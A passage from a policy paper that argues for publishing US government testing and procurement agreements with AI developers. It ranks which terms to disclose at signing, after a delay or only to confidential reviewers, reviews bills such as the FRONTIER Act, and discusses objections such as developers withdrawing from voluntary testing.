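| Exit rights and notice | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | At signing |
| Whether testers get a model without safeguards | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | At signing |
| Limits on use, and who may change the safeguards | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | At signing |
| Date testers received each model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | After a delay |
| Reports of individual incidents | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | After a delay |
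| Names of trusted partners | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | After a delay |
| Capability thresholds, test questions and filter settings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 | Confidential review only |

The harm score determines when to disclose a term, and the total can guide what to ask for first if officials won't agree to everything. Doubling the harm score changes the order in two places. Exit rights drop out of the tie for second place, and the four terms that scored 3 are no longer tied, with the date of each test and the incident reports falling furthest. Someone who gives a lot of weight to secrecy should therefore press for the testing terms before the military ones.

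Terms with a harm score of 0 stay where they are no matter how much weight a reader gives to secrecy. To lower them, a critic would have to argue that disclosing them does some harm, perhaps that developers would stop volunteering if the public could read a minimum testing time.

The total measures how much publishing a term would help outside scrutiny, not how much the term matters for safety. That is why access to a model without safeguards scores below minimum testing time. If the testers had to name the model version they received, the access term's check score would rise to 2 and its total to 4.

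### Public at signing

Most of the terms should be public. The government should post the signed text when the agreement takes effect, with a few details blacked out.

A disclosure rule should cover memoranda of understanding, even though an agency might object that they aren't contracts and so don't belong in a contract register. Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to send Congress the text of certain non-binding documents that US officials sign with foreign governments, as well as the binding agreements. A memorandum with OpenAI may matter more to public safety than many of those.

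Publishing an agreement at signing does not make safety oversight possible if the text contains little detail, as with the British memorandum with OpenAI, or if the important terms are in an unpublished annex.

### Public after a delay

Delayed publication suits information that stops being sensitive at a known point. For example, the date on which CAISI received a model is sensitive only until the model's release. CAISI could record the date on receipt and publish it within two weeks of the release.

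*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill now in Congress, has a usable version of this. It would require the largest AI developers to publish a report on each new model. A developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone publication until it supplies the model without those obligations. But it would have to send the report to a Commerce Department official by the time it began supplying the model confidentially, which would make it hard to rewrite the report after something went wrong.

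The weakness is that the later event may never happen. A model built for classified networks could stay there until the military retires it, and the public would never see the report. So any delay also needs a fixed limit, such as "on general release or after six months, whichever comes first". Officials who want a longer delay should have to publish their request and the reason for it.

### Confidential review

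Capability thresholds and filter settings stay sensitive while they are in use, but someone outside the agency should still read them. That could be legislators, inspectors general (watchdogs inside US departments who also report to Congress) or outside auditors with security clearances.

Congress already has a good model for its own review. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a provision of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the system covered and the expected duration, while a classified annex can hold the rest. This format at least separates what is secret from what isn't, so members know what they may discuss. The paper suggests that Congress also require an update when the Pentagon extends a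 waiver, since a waiver could otherwise last for years without anybody looking at it again.

A briefing is less useful for oversight than the contract itself. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment from Rep. Sara Jacobs that directed the Pentagon to brief the committee by 1 January 2026 on the scope and objectives of the department's frontier AI contract awards, according to ML Strategies (2025). Eight weeks after that deadline, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over permitted uses. A briefing on scope and objectives could easily have skipped that subject, but members who had the contract could have looked up the clause.

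Inspectors general have more time and better access than legislators, but less job security. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as auditors with security clearances. They would check the work of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who under the pre-release framework both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which works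 for Congress, would be a better choice for a Pentagon contract.

Whoever reads the secret part should publish a sentence or two on whether it matches the public part. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a review found no problems or never took place. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found that, as of 30 June, no public information showed whether the committee existed, and the law didn't require the Pentagon to disclose this.

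### The working parts of the rule

A single public register, kept on one website, should list every agreement between the government and an AI developer, including those whose text is partly secret. If the entries were numbered in sequence, readers could see when one was missing.

The register should contain the signed agreement, because the argument over OpenAI's "minimal refusal rates" began with a document that might have been a draft. It should also contain every amendment, numbered and dated, and any annex that defines a term in the main text.

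**A reason for every redaction.** The FRONTIER Act would make a developer describe and justify each redaction in the published document, keep the redacted material for at least five years, and send the regulator a complete copy. For government agreements, the complete copy should go to an inspector general, because the agency that signed the agreement would otherwise be checking its own redactions. The bill also accepts protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a reason to redact, which is too broad to copy because a developer could use it to withhold almost any description of its safeguards.

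The rule should set **a deadline** for disclosure. Thirty days from signature seems realistic, since the Pentagon already has to explain its weapons waivers to Congress within that time. The same deadline should apply to amendments.

A disclosure rule should penalise the officials responsible when an agency fails to publish an agreement. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a possible model in the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027, which restricts officials' travel until they meet certain requirements, such as delivering overdue reports. Losing a conference trip would be a small penalty, but it wouldn't interrupt safety testing. Slovakia's rule, under which an unpublished contract has no effect, would stop the tests, and fining the developer would be unfair when the agency had failed to publish. A paid contract could carry a stronger penalty if the supplier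 were allowed to publish the text itself, so that it wouldn't lose money through an agency's delay.

The agency should issue a yearly statement listing which models it tested, when it received each one, which exceptions the parties used, how many incident reports arrived, and which agreements ended. The FRONTIER Act would require only anonymised totals of reviewed incidents, in a yearly report to Congress and the president from 2028. Those totals wouldn't reveal how often a developer had used the exception for "minor updates".

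An official should sign the statement and confirm that the register is complete. The system would cover perhaps a few dozen agreements, far fewer than Slovakia's register.

### Bills and proposals

The main proposals in Washington mostly concern what developers disclose about themselves, so they would leave the government's own agreements unpublished, but several contain useful parts.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, lists five cosponsors including Trahan, three of them Democrats and two Republicans. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and post a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, who would send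 each assessment to the regulator and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften it before officials see it. The assessment would also have to describe any material limit on what the verifier could examine.

The bill's duty to report incidents improves on California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it couldn't wait for its executives to agree that one had. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office counts loss of control over a model as an incident and doesn't mention injury. Under that wording, the break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified.

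The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only through a written order stating the basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Congress would receive each order, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. Informal pressure could continue despite these limits, because OpenAI agreed to limit its release of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to.

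Other parts of the bill would reduce disclosure. According to PRIA, it would exempt assessment reports from FOIA, which would leave journalists with whatever the developer chose to publish. It would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. States would keep their own procurement rules, so California could probably still require its agencies to publish their agreements with AI companies.

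In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that a uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. That aim had already drawn opposition to the same two members' broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, strongly opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

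The June draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A law that establishes the centre would be a natural place to require publication of its agreements.

Other proposals would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a role. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a measure that would direct the FTC to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Supporters of that measure include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026)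 reports that in October, Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models.

The defence bill comes closest to covering the agreements themselves. Section 817, which appears to be in the Senate's version, would require public reporting of "other transactions" in the same way as other contracts, according to Field. For ordinary contracts, that mostly means award data such as the supplier, the date and the amount. The public award record for OpenAI's prototype contract already contains such data but none of the clauses on safeguards. Section 817 would make it easier to see that an agreement exists, but lawmakers would need to add a requirement to publish the agreement's text.

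Congress could reasonably ask for the terms of the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse in exchange for extending the 2015 cybersecurity act, since GOLD EAGLE relies on the act's legal protections. As of October, the act was due to expire in December. A provision in the House defence bill would extend it to 2035, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supports that provision. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate voted against taking up its own version, according to POGO (2026), a watchdog group. The two chambers were still reconciling the texts in October.

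Stand-alone bills have moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The administration could publish its own agreements now, without waiting for Congress. But a later official could reverse that decision just as easily, and the Commerce Department's May announcement is already gone from its website.

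Britain could extend the Procurement Act's publication duty to unpaid agreements, which would then cover AISI's testing arrangements. The EU relies less on agreements because the AI Act lets the AI Office request access to a model for evaluation. The basic terms of that access are therefore set out in a public law, and a developer can't avoid them by refusing to sign an agreement.

### A disclosure sheet for one testing agreement

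A one-page sheet at the front of each register entry would help readers who won't read the whole agreement. The example below covers CAISI's May 2026 agreement with Google DeepMind. It is based on NIST's announcement and the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

"Unpublished" means the information must exist but nobody has released it. "Unknown" means outsiders can't tell whether the agreement has such a term.

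| Field | What a reader can fill in today | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | CAISI and Google DeepMind | Public |
| Date | Announced 5 May 2026, with no signing date | Partly public |
| Legal status | – | Unpublished |
| End date | – | Unknown |
| Amendments | – | Unknown |
| Subjects of testing | National security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Public in outline |
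| Models covered | – | Unpublished |
| Stage of testing | Before and after release | Public |
| Minimum testing time | – | Unknown |
| Safeguards during tests | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove them | Practice public, duty unknown |
| Access to internal records | – | Unknown |
| Others who see results | A cross-government group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback | Partly public |
| Classified testing | The agreement supports it | Public |
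| Right to publish or edit findings | – | Unknown |
| Effect of a bad result | NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" | Unknown |
| Incident duty | – | Unknown |
| Exit rights | – | Unknown |
| Models tested so far, with dates | – | Unpublished |

Most of the public fields describe the work in general terms. Nearly every field that could show a breach is empty. NIST also described the three new agreements together, so a reader can't tell whether Google negotiated anything that Microsoft and xAI didn't.

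An official with a copy of the agreement could probably complete the sheet in an afternoon, and few of the answers would help an attacker. "Minimum testing time: none" would be an acceptable and informative entry. Each field should cite a clause number so that readers can check the sheet against the agreement.

### If companies stop volunteering

A developer that dislikes publication can leave a voluntary agreement, and publishing the agreement does little for oversight if the tests stop. Evidence from other industries gives this objection some support. Oil and mining companies cut their investment when they had to report payments and some of their competitors didn't. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a proposed limit on share buybacks could make companies leave defence work entirely, though such a limit would cost shareholders far more than publishing a notice period would.

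But keeping terms secret hasn't guaranteed access either. AISI's terms were unpublished when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it, and pressure from the White House seems a likelier cause than fear of publicity. Developers would also have reasons to stay in agreements if the terms were published, since they want government customers and would like to avoid the kind of treatment Anthropic received in 2026. OpenAI has let the British government and California publish their memoranda with it and has continued to work with both.

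The government can reduce the risk by applying the rule to every developer on the same day, so that none is at a disadvantage. It could also put the common terms in one public standard form and negotiate only each developer's special conditions.

A comparison between countries could help settle the question. If Britain published its testing terms and the United States didn't, researchers could track how many of the same new models each government received before release. In a hypothetical case, both receive ten out of ten in the year before publication, but a year later CAISI still receives ten and AISI receives six. Publication would be the obvious explanation, unless something like the White House's request in September also happened that year. Both governments would have to list the models they tested, which neither does now.

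If developers did withdraw from voluntary testing because a clause was published, legislators would learn how fragile voluntary testing is, which would strengthen the case for making it a legal duty. But a dangerous model might go untested in the meantime.

### If promises move into side letters

The parties could publish a bland agreement and put the real terms in an email. This is realistic because the White House has already cleared trusted partners through 28 messages, most of them emails.

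The rule should cover any written promise about access, safeguards, incidents or exit, whatever the parties call it, though it would miss most spoken promises. Each agreement should also state that no other promises exist. In a binding contract, this clause makes a side letter hard to enforce, so the party that benefits from a promise has a reason to put it in the main text. The clause does much less in a memorandum, which nobody expected to enforce in court. There the main protection is that an official certifies that the register is complete and would have to explain any side letter that surfaced later.

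An inspector general could count the unlisted promises and publish the number. CAISI has so few known agreements that the inspector could read the whole correspondence file for each one. Outsiders would sometimes notice an unlisted promise too. If the yearly statement showed that CAISI had examined a developer's training records, and no published clause gave it that right, a journalist would know to ask for the missing document.

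### If the terms become vaguer

Publication could also lead cautious lawyers to write vaguer terms. They might replace "thirty days before release" with "a reasonable period", which would make a breach hard to prove. This would harm safety directly, because CAISI's staff would no longer have a specific number of days to insist on.

The evidence is mixed on whether publication makes agreements vaguer. Britain's published memorandum with OpenAI is extremely vague, but outsiders can't compare it with a secret one, so publication may not be the reason. NIST says that its unpublished agreements "were drafted with the flexibility required" to keep up with advances in AI, which suggests that secret terms can be loose too. In OpenAI's Pentagon contract, the wording on surveillance became more specific after critics read the first version.

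The disclosure sheet is a partial remedy, because some of its fields would accept only a number or the word "none". A developer could still write "a reasonable period" in the agreement, but the sheet would then have to list the minimum as "none". Rivals that had promised 30 days would probably point this out.

Testing the objection would require counting the definite terms in agreements signed before and after the rule took effect. Because the older texts are secret, an inspector general would have to do the counting and publish only the totals. If the average agreement had seven definite terms before the rule and four afterwards, the critics would have a strong case, and the government should consider keeping some of the numbers in agreements for confidential review.
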